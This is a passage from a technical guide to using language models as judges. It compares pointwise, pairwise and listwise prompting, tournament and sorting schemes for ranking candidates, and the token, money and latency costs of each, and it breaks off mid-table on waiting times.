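Reasoning also matters less when the prompt contains the correct answer. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges a reference answer and let them write either 10 tokens or up to 8,192. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better with 10 tokens, presumably because they only had to match a result. On general tasks, 8 of 13 did better with the longer limit, which raised Qwen3 4B from 71% to 95% on a test of what pronouns refer to. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*,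 Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) also supplied the correct answer, and their ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were about equally accurate at low and medium reasoning effort.

The right amount of reasoning also depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grades on 84% of 200 proofs whether it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens or 10,400. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), GPT-5.6 models sometimes did worse with a little reasoning than with none when judging how well AI agents had used a computer.

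Developers can limit reasoning to the cases that need it, but they shouldn't rely on the judge to choose them. When Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen3 models to assess whether a comparison needed reasoning, the answer was yes more than 99% of the time. A small separate network trained to make this choice did much better. With this network, a Llama judge reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 79.9% when it reasoned every time, and used half as much computation.

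### Output length per call

A verdict alone takes one or a few tokens. An explanation of three or four sentences takes roughly 100, and the trained judges of Whitehouse and colleagues wrote 300 to 500. Reasoning length varies far more. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.5 used a median of 59 reasoning tokens for a short moral verdict at low effort and 161 at high effort, while GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort used no reasoning tokens in 60% of calls. The judges in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had a limit of about 130,000 tokens per call.

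The table shows the total output for a pool of 20. The pairwise column assumes a round robin in both orders.

| What the judge writes | Pointwise, 20 calls | Pairwise, 380 calls | Listwise, 1 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict or scores | 20 | 380 | about 160 |
| Moderate reasoning (350 tokens per answer, 500 per pair) | 7,000 | 190,000 | 350–7,000 |
| Long reasoning (2,400 tokens per call) | 48,000 | 912,000 | 2,400–48,000 |

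The bare figures assume one token per verdict and eight for each name and score in a list. At the low end of the listwise ranges, the judge writes as much about the whole pool as a pointwise judge writes about one answer; at the high end, it writes that much about every candidate. A listwise prompt therefore reduces reasoning output only if the judge writes less about each candidate, which may make it less careful.

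### Access to the probabilities

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can read all its token probabilities. Commercial services are more restrictive, especially with reasoning models. The OpenAI developer forum post *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message for GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities). In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user could get logprobs from those two models with reasoning turned off, but not when the service enforced an output schema. A developer might therefore have to choose between a guaranteed format and an expected score. The older GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason, supplies logprobs, according to *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*.

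In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and seemingly every other model they tried, also rejected requests for log probabilities. All these reports concern models older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so a developer should test the exact model and settings before planning to use expected scores.

A program without access to the probabilities can run the same prompt several times and average the written scores. This also works after long reasoning, because each run can reach a different conclusion. Whitehouse and colleagues found that averaging reduced ties and raised accuracy for their pointwise judges, but ten runs produce ten times the output.

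For pairwise verdicts, the judge can state a probability. In Landesberg's test on 490 pairs, stated probabilities were off by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 27 for token probabilities. Answers whose token probability of winning was below 20% won 31% of the time. Token probabilities can still help rank candidates, but a 97% preference isn't a reliable estimate of how often the preferred answer wins.

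## How the number of prompts grows with the pool

A judge that writes one letter per call can still be slow and expensive if the pool needs thousands of calls. For a pool of n candidates, pointwise scoring takes n calls, and listwise prompting takes one if the whole pool fits in the prompt. In a pairwise round robin, each candidate meets n − 1 others. The product n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so the round robin takes n(n − 1)/2 calls if each pair is shown in one order and n(n − 1) if it is shown in both.

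| Candidates | Pointwise | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, both orders | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 90 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 380 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 1, or 9 in windows of 20 |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 multiplies the pointwise calls by 10 and the round-robin calls by 110. Few developers would pay for 9,900 calls to answer one search query, so most pairwise systems skip some pairs. The next table counts comparisons, each of which takes one call, or two if the program runs each pair in both orders.

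| Method | What it finds | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Full order | 190 | 4,950 |
| Knockout | Winner | 19 | 99 |
| Sorting | Full order | about 86 | about 660 |
| Three repeated passes | Top three, in order | 54 | 294 |
| Random pairs, five per candidate | Approximate scores | 50 | 250 |

The cheaper methods rely more heavily on each verdict, so a single mistake can do more damage than it would in a round robin.

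### Knockouts

A knockout pairs off the candidates, drops the losers and repeats until one is left. Each comparison removes one candidate, so a pool of n candidates always takes n − 1 comparisons.

One wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate from a knockout. In the earlier example with a cycle, the judge got only one pair of psychologists wrong, preferring Bandura to Skinner. If the draw pairs Skinner with Pavlov or Thorndike first, he never meets Bandura and wins. If it pairs him with Bandura, he is out after one comparison and Pavlov wins.

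In a knockout tournament, an answer from a bigger pool has to win more rounds. If only one of eight answers is right and the judge picks it in 88% of comparisons, its chance of winning all three rounds is 0.88³, or about 68%. The chance that a right answer wins is higher when the pool has several, because another can still win if one is eliminated.

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, tested this on 300 chess questions that asked for a legal square to complete the last move. GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers to each question, and GPT-5-mini compared them in pairs. Each comparison took 10 calls, because GPT-5-mini judged the pair in both orders with five prompts, each with its own criterion or method of checking. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the combined vote favored the right one 87.9% of the time.

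| Method | Comparisons | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0 | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 72.3% |
| Round robin | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | – | 80.0% |

A Swiss system keeps every candidate in and pairs those with similar records, while double elimination drops a candidate only after two losses. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of a round robin's benefit. But its recovery was 56%, compared with 81% for the round robin, so the 21 extra comparisons did improve recovery. Luck in the draw mattered less, as five random draws gave results between 68.7% and 71.3%.

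Double elimination isn't reliably better than a plain knockout. In finding the best chess move, it did better with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but worse with GPT-5.2's. *ArenaRL* (2026) reports that double elimination with a random draw ranked answers less faithfully than a single knockout with good seeding, using a similar number of comparisons.

Another way to protect a knockout is to repeat each comparison K times and take the majority. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit on the chance that the final answer is wrong:

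(1 − g)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ × e^(−2K(p − 0.5)²)

Here g is the chance that a generated answer is right, and p is the chance that the judge prefers a right answer to a wrong one. The first term covers pools with no right answer, and the second covers mistakes in the ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. With eight candidates and p = 0.88, the second term is 17% for K = 10 and under 1% for K = 20.

This assumes that repeated verdicts are independent, but a judge that misreads an answer once will often misread it again. In Guan and Du's chess test, a knockout with one general prompt ("which solution is better?") got 59.3% right. Repeating that prompt five times raised accuracy only to 61.7%, while the five different prompts reached 70.0%. Varying the prompt seems a much better use of extra calls than repeating it.

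A knockout also reveals little about how the losers rank, since the second-best candidate may lose in the first round. If the verdicts are consistent, though, the second-best candidate must be one of those that lost directly to the winner. A pool of 20 has at most five of these, so finding the second-best takes at most four more comparisons. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) has the judge score both answers in each match and averages each answer's scores. Even a first-round loser therefore gets a score, but it comes from one match, while the winner's is an average over several.

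### Sorting

Quicksort picks one candidate as a pivot, compares the others with it, and then sorts the winners and the losers separately in the same way. Heapsort arranges the candidates in a tree in which each one has beaten those directly below it, then repeatedly removes the top candidate and repairs the tree. Both take roughly n log₂ n comparisons to sort n candidates fully.

Both algorithms infer part of the order instead of comparing every pair. If Skinner beats the pivot and Thorndike loses to it, quicksort puts Skinner above Thorndike without comparing them, so a wrong verdict involving the pivot can also put other pairs in the wrong order. With the verdicts from the psychologist example and Bandura as the pivot, quicksort puts Pavlov and Thorndike above Bandura and Skinner below, so Skinner, the best candidate, finishes last. If Pavlov is the pivot, the order comes out right because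 Skinner is never compared with Bandura. In heapsort, a wrong verdict can leave a strong candidate below a weak one until the weak one moves up.

Ties can mislead a sorting program too. In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026) had several models compare every pair among 100 passages per search query, and recorded a tie when a model chose a different passage after the two were swapped in the prompt. The 100 passages form 161,700 groups of three. GPT-4's verdicts formed a cycle in only about 79 of these groups, but about 4,450 others had inconsistent ties, such as A tying with B and B tying with C while C beat A.

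Sorting also takes time because later comparisons depend on earlier ones. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) uses a bitonic network, a sorting method with a fixed schedule that can run many comparisons at once. It makes on the order of n(log n)² comparisons in (log n)² rounds. For 16 candidates, it makes 80 comparisons in 10 rounds. A round robin makes 120 but can run them all at once, so it may be the simpler choice for small pools.

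### Repeated passes for the top few

A search engine may need only the ten best results in order. Qin and colleagues start at the bottom of an existing ranking, compare neighbors, and swap them if the lower one wins. One pass carries the best candidate to the top, as in bubble sort. Each later pass finds the next best and can stop one place earlier than the last, so finding the top k of n candidates takes kn − k(k + 1)/2 comparisons, or 945 for the top 10 of 100.

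With FLAN-UL2 as the judge on 43 search queries, ten passes gave an NDCG@10 of 0.727, compared with 0.724 for a full round robin and 0.719 for heapsort. On 54 other queries, the figures were 0.705, 0.707 and 0.694. Skipping most of the pairs therefore barely reduced ranking quality here.

But these passes began with a search engine's ranking, which was already fairly good. Suppose the psychologists start in the order Pavlov, Bandura, Skinner, Thorndike, and the judge again wrongly prefers Bandura to Skinner. Thorndike loses to Skinner, Skinner loses to Bandura, and Bandura loses to Pavlov. The order doesn't change, so further passes repeat the same comparisons. Thorndike would beat Bandura, but the two are never compared because Skinner is between them. One wrong verdict can therefore also block every candidate below it.

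Zeng and colleagues tested this by reversing the search engine's ranking, so that the best passages started furthest from the top. The table gives NDCG@10 for three of their seven judges.

| Judge | Repeated passes: search order | Repeated passes: reversed | Heapsort: search order | Heapsort: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.654 | 0.415 | 0.685 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.724 | 0.650 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
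| GPT-4 | 0.720 | 0.677 | 0.735 | 0.729 |

Heapsort's results were barely worse without a useful starting order. Drafts from one model usually lack such an order, so heapsort is probably the safer of the two methods for them. The proposed remedy of merging several rankings limits the effect of one bad run, but each run needs its own full set of calls.

### Random pairs and chosen pairs

A program can also compare a random selection of pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the results. The pairs have to link all the candidates, directly or through others, which takes at least n − 1 comparisons. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) draws pairs at random but makes sure every text appears at least once.

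A wrong verdict does less damage here because it eliminates no candidate and affects no later comparison. One mistake changes a candidate's win rate by 2.5 percentage points if the candidate has 40 comparisons, and by 50 points if it has only two.

The method works for pools too large for a round robin. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) describes how GPT-5-mini ranked 1,000 conference papers. The program paired the papers at random in each of 40 rounds, which made 20,000 comparisons, or about 4% of the 499,500 possible pairs.

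According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), a 2024 comparison by Liusie and colleagues found that win rates and Bradley–Terry scores performed almost identically when the judge had compared every pair. When the judge had compared only some of the pairs, Bradley–Terry scores had a small but consistent advantage.

Choosing pairs according to the results so far can save more calls. In *HumorRank* (2026), two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, ranked nine models by how funny their output was. When the judges compared all 36 pairs for each prompt, the average Kendall correlation between their rankings was 0.889. A Swiss design with 12 pairs gave 0.861, and one with 8 pairs gave 0.806. These figures measure only how well the judges agree with each other, so they don't show whether the rankings are accurate.

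Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, looked for the top 10 of 100 passages using a fixed number of model calls. Their best adaptive method runs small tournaments and concentrates its comparisons on the likely top candidates. They also tried prompting the model once per pair, with the two passages in random order, instead of once in each order. They used FLAN-T5-XL, a small open model from 2022, to compare the passages. The table shows NDCG@10 after 100, 300 and 500 calls.

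| Method | Both orders: 100 | 300 | 500 | One random order: 100 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes | 0.493 | 0.564 | 0.605 | 0.559 | 0.620 | 0.654 |
| Quicksort | 0.559 | 0.562 | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.576 | 0.638 |
| Heapsort | 0.068 | 0.230 | 0.682 | 0.066 | 0.685 | 0.687 |
| Adaptive tournaments | 0.301 | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.614 | 0.680 | 0.680 |

Heapsort was the best method when it had enough calls to finish, but a heapsort that runs out of calls halfway leaves a worse ranking than the search engine's own, which scored about 0.493. A developer with a hard limit on calls should therefore check that the sort can finish within it.

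Prompting with one random order per pair was better than prompting with both orders in nearly every cell of the results table, even though swapping the order changed the preferred passage in 20.6% of pairs. The bias largely balances out over many pairs, and the program can compare twice as many pairs with the same number of prompts. A single random order is riskier in a knockout, where one biased comparison can decide whether a candidate is eliminated.

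The adaptive method's advantage also depends on the data. Across seven datasets, it averaged a score of 0.568 with 232 calls per query, while ten repeated passes averaged 0.604 with 941 calls. Nearly all of the difference in score came from Touché and SciFact, where the search engine's ranking was already strong and the repeated passes changed it less. On the other five datasets, the adaptive method averaged 0.615 and the repeated passes averaged 0.617.

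### Batches and reused verdicts

Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025), in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, argue for minimizing the number of inferences rather than the number of comparisons. A developer running an open model can process several prompts together in a batch, and they count each batch as one inference. Quicksort suits batching because its comparisons with a pivot don't depend on one another. Heapsort can't use batches within a query because each comparison depends on the previous result. Repeated passes can't either, but they often compare the same two neighbors again, so the program can save the verdict and reuse it.

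The table shows their results for finding the top 10 of 100 passages on the same 43 queries, with the small model FLAN-T5-Large as the judge.

| Method | Comparisons | Inferences | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 231 | 231 | 0.650 |
| Quicksort, batches of 2 | 249 | 129 | 0.637 |
| Quicksort, batches of 128 | 249 | 14 | 0.637 |
| Repeated passes | 844 | 844 | 0.634 |
| Repeated passes, verdicts reused | 844 | 388 | 0.634 |

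Heapsort needs the fewest comparisons, but quicksort needs 44% fewer inferences than heapsort with batches of only two. Reusing verdicts cut the inferences for repeated passes by 46% on average across all the models and datasets tested.

Fewer inferences don't always take less time, because a larger batch can take longer to process. On six datasets, quicksort with batches of 128 was 5.52 times as fast as heapsort on average. With batches of two, it took about 10% longer than heapsort, despite using fewer inferences. Unlike reusing verdicts, batching doesn't reduce the number of prompts, so a developer who pays a provider for each prompt's tokens gets no automatic discount.

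Wisznia and colleagues describe accuracy as relatively stable across the algorithms for a given dataset, but there were exceptions. On SciFact, FLAN-T5-Large scored 0.579 with this version of quicksort, 0.675 with heapsort and 0.692 with repeated passes. Quicksort's results were considerably worse than the search engine's own ranking, which scored 0.679.

### Sliding windows

When a pool of n candidates is too long for one listwise prompt, the usual solution is a sliding window. The judge ranks the last w candidates in the existing order, the window moves up s places, and the judge ranks again. The window moves up n − w places in total, so one pass takes (n − w)/s + 1 calls, rounded up. With 100 candidates, a window of 20 and a step of 10, that is 80/10 + 1 = 9 calls.

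Consecutive windows share w − s candidates, here the ten that the judge has just ranked highest. If every ranking is correct, one pass brings the ten best candidates to the top in order but doesn't fully sort the other 90. If the judge wrongly puts a strong candidate in the bottom half of a window, the next window leaves it out, and only another pass can move it up.

Smaller windows need more passes. Zhuang and colleagues used models that could read only 512 tokens, so their windows held four passages and moved by two. One pass over 100 passages took 49 calls and could bring only two passages to the top. Finding the top 10 took five passes, or 245 calls.

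### Setwise prompts

Zhuang and colleagues proposed a compromise called setwise prompting, in which the judge sees a few candidates and names only the best. With three candidates per prompt, a program can find the winner among 100 in about 50 calls instead of 99, because each call eliminates two candidates. The same prompt can replace pairwise comparisons in heapsort or repeated passes. But a wrong pick can do more harm than a wrong pairwise verdict, because it places one candidate above all the others in the prompt.

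The table gives their 2023 results for finding the top 10 of 100 passages, averaged over 43 queries. The judge was FLAN-T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, yes or no | 100 | 16,000 | – | 0.644 |
| Listwise, five passes | 245 | 119,000 | 2,800 | 0.662 |
| Pairwise, round robin | 9,900 | 2,795,000 | 49,500 | 0.699 |
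| Pairwise, heapsort | about 480 | 109,000 | 2,400 | 0.708 |
| Pairwise, repeated passes | about 1,740 | 394,000 | 8,700 | 0.679 |
| Setwise, heapsort | 130 | 42,000 | 650 | 0.706 |
| Setwise, repeated passes | 468 | 151,000 | 2,300 | 0.711 |

The call counts for the two pairwise sorting methods are double the published figures of 239 and 871, which appear to count comparisons rather than calls. The judge generated 10 tokens per comparison, versus 5 per call in the round robin, which is consistent with each comparison using two calls, one for each order of the answers.

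Setwise heapsort used 62% fewer input tokens than pairwise heapsort and was almost exactly as accurate. Sorting also matched the round robin's accuracy with a small fraction of the calls. The listwise score was low partly because of the judge's size and the tiny windows. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, listwise prompting scored 0.712 on the same queries, ahead of setwise heapsort at 0.693.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried up to nine passages per setwise prompt, which was faster but often less accurate. To stay within the 512-token limit, they had to cut each passage from 128 tokens to 45, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Current models accept far longer prompts, so the best set size for them could well be larger.

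### Sorting thousands of candidates with lists

A sorting algorithm can also use full listwise rankings as its basic step. LISTK, the database system from Shin and colleagues, ranks about 20 records per call. A knockout with groups of 20 eliminates 19 candidates per call, so finding the best of 5,183 scientific abstracts would take about 273 calls, compared with 5,182 for a pairwise knockout.

LISTK can also run a version of quicksort with several pivots. The judge first ranks the pivots. Each later prompt then combines some of them with new candidates, and the ranking shows which pivots each candidate falls between. More pivots divide the pool more finely but leave less room for new candidates in each prompt. By the paper's calculation, the best number of pivots for lists of 20 is about six when sorting everything and four when only selecting the top group.

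An optional filter shuffles the records into groups of 20 and keeps only the best from each. For the 5,183 abstracts, this takes 260 calls and leaves 260 candidates. If every ranking is correct, about 98% of the true top 10 should survive, since two of them rarely land in the same group. The filter would work poorly for finding the top 1,000, because most groups would contain several of them.

These call counts assume a judge that makes no mistakes. In practice, a later call may reverse the order of two pivots. LISTK then keeps the original order, which saves calls but preserves any mistake in the first ranking. To make such conflicts less likely, it includes the pivots' order in the prompt.

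Shin and colleagues tested LISTK on 25 queries with the open ranker RankZephyr. LISTK took about half as long as pairwise sorting with the same model and found the top 10 about as reliably. Lists of about 20 were fastest, because shorter lists needed more calls and longer ones made each call much slower. The order within the top 10 got worse as lists grew, so LISTK can sort those ten again using pairwise comparisons, which added at most 4% to the running time.

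The ranker mattered more than the sorting method. When Shin and colleagues replaced RankZephyr with two general-purpose models of similar size, Zephyr 7B and Qwen3 8B, the listwise algorithms' accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 8B still achieved a slightly higher NDCG@10 than LISTK in a pairwise quicksort, but took far longer.

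## What the prompts cost in tokens, money and time

For a pool of 20 answers, a listwise prompt takes one call and a pairwise round robin takes 190, but the listwise prompt has to contain all 20 answers. Providers charge mainly by the token, so a call with a longer prompt costs more. When the answers are long, the single listwise prompt can cost more than half as much as 20 pointwise prompts.

### Input tokens

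Let q be the number of tokens in the question and instructions, c the number in each candidate, and n the number of candidates. The total input is then:

- Pointwise: n(q + c)
- Pairwise round robin, one order: n(n − 1)/2 × (q + 2c)
- Listwise: q + nc

The table uses 20 candidates and a 200-token question with instructions. A long answer, such as a detailed reply to a customer, has 300 tokens, and a short one, such as a psychologist's name, has 5. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the pairwise figure.

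| Strategy | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 10,000 | 4,100 |
| Pairwise, one order | 152,000 | 39,900 |
| Listwise | 6,200 | 300 |

Pointwise and listwise prompting both include each candidate once, but pointwise prompting repeats the question and instructions for every candidate, so listwise prompting saves (n − 1)q tokens. The saving is 3,800 tokens in both columns, which is 93% of the pointwise input for short answers and 38% for long ones.

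The saving is also large when the candidates share a long document. Suppose the 20 long answers all summarize the same contract, which brings q to 5,000 tokens. Pointwise prompting then needs 106,000 input tokens, compared with 11,000 for listwise prompting.

A round robin repeats the candidates as well as the question, since each candidate appears in 19 comparisons. It needs about 15 times as much input as pointwise scoring for the long answers and about 10 times as much for the short ones. A knockout makes only 19 comparisons in total, which take 15,200 tokens for the long answers. For the short ones it takes 3,990, slightly less than pointwise scoring.

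Doubling the pool to 40 long answers nearly doubles the listwise input, to 12,200 tokens, and roughly quadruples the round-robin input, to 624,000. Listwise prompting can lose its advantage over pointwise scoring if it is repeated to reduce position bias. Three shuffled lists of 20 long answers take 18,600 tokens, almost twice as many as pointwise scoring, though three lists of short answers take only 900.

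### Output tokens

Output length grows in proportion to the number of candidates under both pointwise and listwise prompting. If the judge writes only scores, scoring 20 candidates takes 20 output tokens with pointwise prompting and about 160 with listwise prompting, because the listwise reply has to identify each candidate.

Justifications add many more tokens. If the judge writes 100 tokens about each candidate in a pool of 20, pointwise or listwise prompting takes 2,000 extra tokens. A pairwise round robin takes 19,000 if the judge writes 100 tokens about each pair. With 40 candidates, the totals rise to 4,000 and 78,000.

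Output tokens also cost more than input tokens, and the gap has grown. Zhuang and colleagues noted that OpenAI charged twice as much for output as for input in October 2023. For the late-2026 models priced below, the ratio is five to one. At that ratio, a 100-token justification costs as much as 500 input tokens, the length of a whole pointwise prompt for one long answer.

### A worked bill

*EcoRank* (Rashid, Meem and colleagues, 2024) calculates the cost of a call as the number of input tokens times their price, plus the number of output tokens times their price, plus any fixed fee the provider charges. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with no fee per call. At these prices, pointwise scoring of the 20 long answers costs 4 cents for input and 0.04 cents for 20 one-token scores.

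This table gives the cost of judging 1,000 such pools. The reasoning row is based on 350 tokens per answer or 500 per pair, as in the earlier comparison of output lengths. The low end of the listwise range is based on 350 reasoning tokens for the whole pool, and the high end on 350 for each answer.

| What the judge writes | Pointwise | Pairwise, one order | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores or verdicts only | $40 | $612 | $28 |
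| With 100-token justifications | $80 | $992 | $68 |
| With moderate reasoning | $180 | $2,512 | $35–168 |

When the judge model generates reasoning, output tokens account for more than three-quarters of the cost of pointwise and pairwise prompting. The length of the prompt then affects the cost less than the amount of text the model generates about each answer.

Output tokens also reduce the listwise cost advantage when the candidate answers are short. The listwise prompt has 93% fewer input tokens than pointwise scoring, but it costs only 74% less when the model outputs scores alone ($4.40 for 1,000 pools, compared with $16.80). If the model also writes a justification for each answer, listwise scoring costs $44 and pointwise $57, a saving of only 22%.

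The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of strategy. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs one-fortieth as much as Opus 5.5 for prompts of this length, so it could run the entire round robin on 1,000 pools of long answers for about $15. That is less than the cost of pointwise scoring with Opus, though a cheaper judge may also make more mistakes. OpenAI lists its small GPT-6 Luna model at the same prices as Haiku, $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, twice as much as Opus, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

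### Reasoning that doesn't appear in the reply

A developer can't estimate the bill from the visible reply if the judge is a reasoning model. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning tokens as output, and a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, 10,000 reasoning tokens cost 40 cents. If every call used that many, 20 pointwise calls would cost $8 for reasoning alone, and a round robin of 190 calls would cost $76.

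Asking for a one-letter verdict doesn't prevent a model from reasoning first. Some models let developers turn reasoning off, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject that setting. They may reason only briefly about an easy comparison, so the best way to estimate the bill is to run a small sample and read the token counts that OpenAI returns with each response.

A limit on output tokens also counts reasoning, so if the limit is strict, the model may reach it before writing any visible text, and the developer still pays for the input and the reasoning. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when developers first try its reasoning models. If a call runs out of tokens during reasoning, the program loses one score with pointwise prompting and the scores for the whole pool with listwise prompting.

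### Discounts for repeated text

As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token. With prompt caching, the provider stores these results for the beginning of the prompt, called the prefix, and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. OpenAI requires the entire prefix to match. A pointwise prompt should therefore start with the question and instructions and end with the candidate, because putting the candidate first would make every prefix different.

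For Opus 5.5, storing a prefix on the first call costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it on each later call costs 0.05 times the normal price. Over the 20 pointwise calls in the contract example, the 5,000 shared tokens therefore cost as much as 5,000 × (1.25 + 19 × 0.05) = 11,000 ordinary input tokens, instead of 100,000. The next table adds the candidates, which still cost the full price.

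| Strategy | Input cost per pool, no caching | Input cost per pool, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 42 cents | 7 cents |
| Pairwise, one order | $4.26 | 67 cents |
| Listwise | 4 cents | 4 cents |

The single listwise prompt contains the contract only once, so caching saves nothing within the pool. Caching cuts the input cost of pointwise scoring from almost ten times the listwise cost to about one and a half times. The round robin remains expensive because it repeats the candidates as well as the contract. Grouping comparisons that have the same first answer can save some of that cost, because that answer then becomes part of the shared prefix.

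A prefix must reach a minimum length to get the caching discount. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a minimum of 512 tokens for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI requires 1,024 for GPT-5.6 and later models. The 200-token question and instructions in the first example would get no discount from either company.

Making the prompt longer can actually lower the bill. OpenAI gives a formula for deciding when to expand a prefix of L tokens to the minimum length M. Expansion is cheaper if:

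L > M(r + (w − r)/N)

Here w and r are the price multipliers for storing and reusing the prefix, and N is the number of calls. For 20 calls at Opus 5.5's rates, the break-even point is about 56 tokens. Expanding the 200-token prefix to 512 tokens reduces its total cost from the equivalent of 4,000 ordinary tokens to about 1,130. For long answers, listwise prompting then saves only 13% of the pointwise input cost, down from 38%.

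The extra 312 tokens could describe the rubric's levels or give examples of graded answers. These additions can change the scores as well as the price, so the developer should test the longer prompt before adopting it. If the rubric comes before the question, calls for other questions can reuse it too.

Caching can conflict with sending calls in parallel. With Anthropic's API, a stored prefix becomes available only once the first response begins. If a program sends all 20 calls at once, they may all be billed at the higher price for storing the prefix instead of the discounted price for reusing it. The program can avoid this by sending one call, waiting for the response to begin, and then sending the other 19. OpenAI's newer models accept a separate request that stores a prefix without generating a reply.

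Stored prefixes also expire. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default, restarting that period whenever a call reuses them, while OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes by default on newer models. On GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI places the text in the request's top-level "instructions" field after the rest of the input and always charges full price for it. A reusable rubric can get the discount if it goes in the first developer message instead.

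### Batch discounts and long-prompt prices

Anthropic takes 50% off the price of both input and output tokens if a developer submits calls as a batch and doesn't need immediate replies. The developer can combine this discount with prompt caching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same batch discount for that model.

A batch discount halves the bill for every strategy, so it doesn't change which is cheapest. It suits pointwise scoring and round robins best because their prompts don't depend on earlier results. A knockout among 20 candidates would need five batches, because each round's prompts depend on the previous round's winners. A developer with a thousand pools could still put the first round of every pool into one batch, the second round into the next, and so on.

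Long prompts can cost more per token. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for input and output when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. A listwise prompt with 333 long answers would contain 100,100 tokens and cost about 5 cents for input. Scoring the same answers pointwise would use 166,500 tokens but cost 1.7 cents for input, because each prompt would stay far below the threshold. GPT-6 Astra has a similar surcharge above 272,000 input tokens, while Opus 5.5 costs the same per token throughout its million-token context.

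### Spending a fixed budget

If the budget can't cover every comparison, a developer can combine strategies and models. EcoRank, a method Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2024, spends half of a fixed budget on pointwise yes/no questions to a more expensive model. Passages that get a Yes move to the top, those that get a No move to the bottom, and those the model hasn't judged stay in the middle. It spends the other half on pairwise comparisons by a cheaper model to move the better passages further up.

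Rashid and colleagues tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search questions, with 50 passages per question. The expensive model was FLAN-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, and the cheap one was FLAN-T5-Large, with about 800 million and an assumed price one-third as high. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives each question 100 points if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on, then averages the scores.

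| Budget per question | Pointwise only | Pairwise only | EcoRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 cents | 46.8 | 51.9 | 52.8 |
| 0.11 cents | 44.9 | 46.0 | 50.7 |
| 0.05 cents | 43.1 | 42.8 | 46.8 |

Pairwise comparison was clearly better than pointwise scoring with the largest budget but slightly worse with the smallest, which paid for comparing too few passages. EcoRank scored highest at each budget, but its lead over pairwise comparison was small with the largest budget, where EcoRank used the expensive model for both stages.

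At the middle budget, using both prompt types with only the expensive model raised the score from 46.0 to 48.6. Using the cheap model for the comparisons raised it to 50.7, because the same money paid for more comparisons. Tests of other splits on two datasets also supported dividing the budget roughly in half.

These models are old, so the exact budgets matter less now. At Haiku 5.5's price, 0.57 cents buys 57,000 input tokens, compared with 20,000 from FLAN-T5-XL in the experiment, which is enough to score 50 short passages several times. The approach still makes sense for larger pools or expensive judges, but the best way to split the budget may well differ with current models. The order of the models could change too, since a strong judge may be more useful in the final comparisons than in a simple filter.

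### Waiting time

A cheaper strategy can take longer than a more expensive one. A program can run all pointwise or round-robin calls at once, but knockout rounds, sliding windows and heapsort comparisons have to run one after another. A listwise prompt needs only one call, but that call can still be slow because the model writes its reply one token at a time.

Suppose a judge writes 50 tokens a second and gives a 100-token justification for every answer or pair. Ignoring the time to process the prompts, a pool of 20 would take roughly this long:

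| Method | Steps in sequence | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | 2 seconds |
| Pairwise round robin | 1 | 2 seconds |
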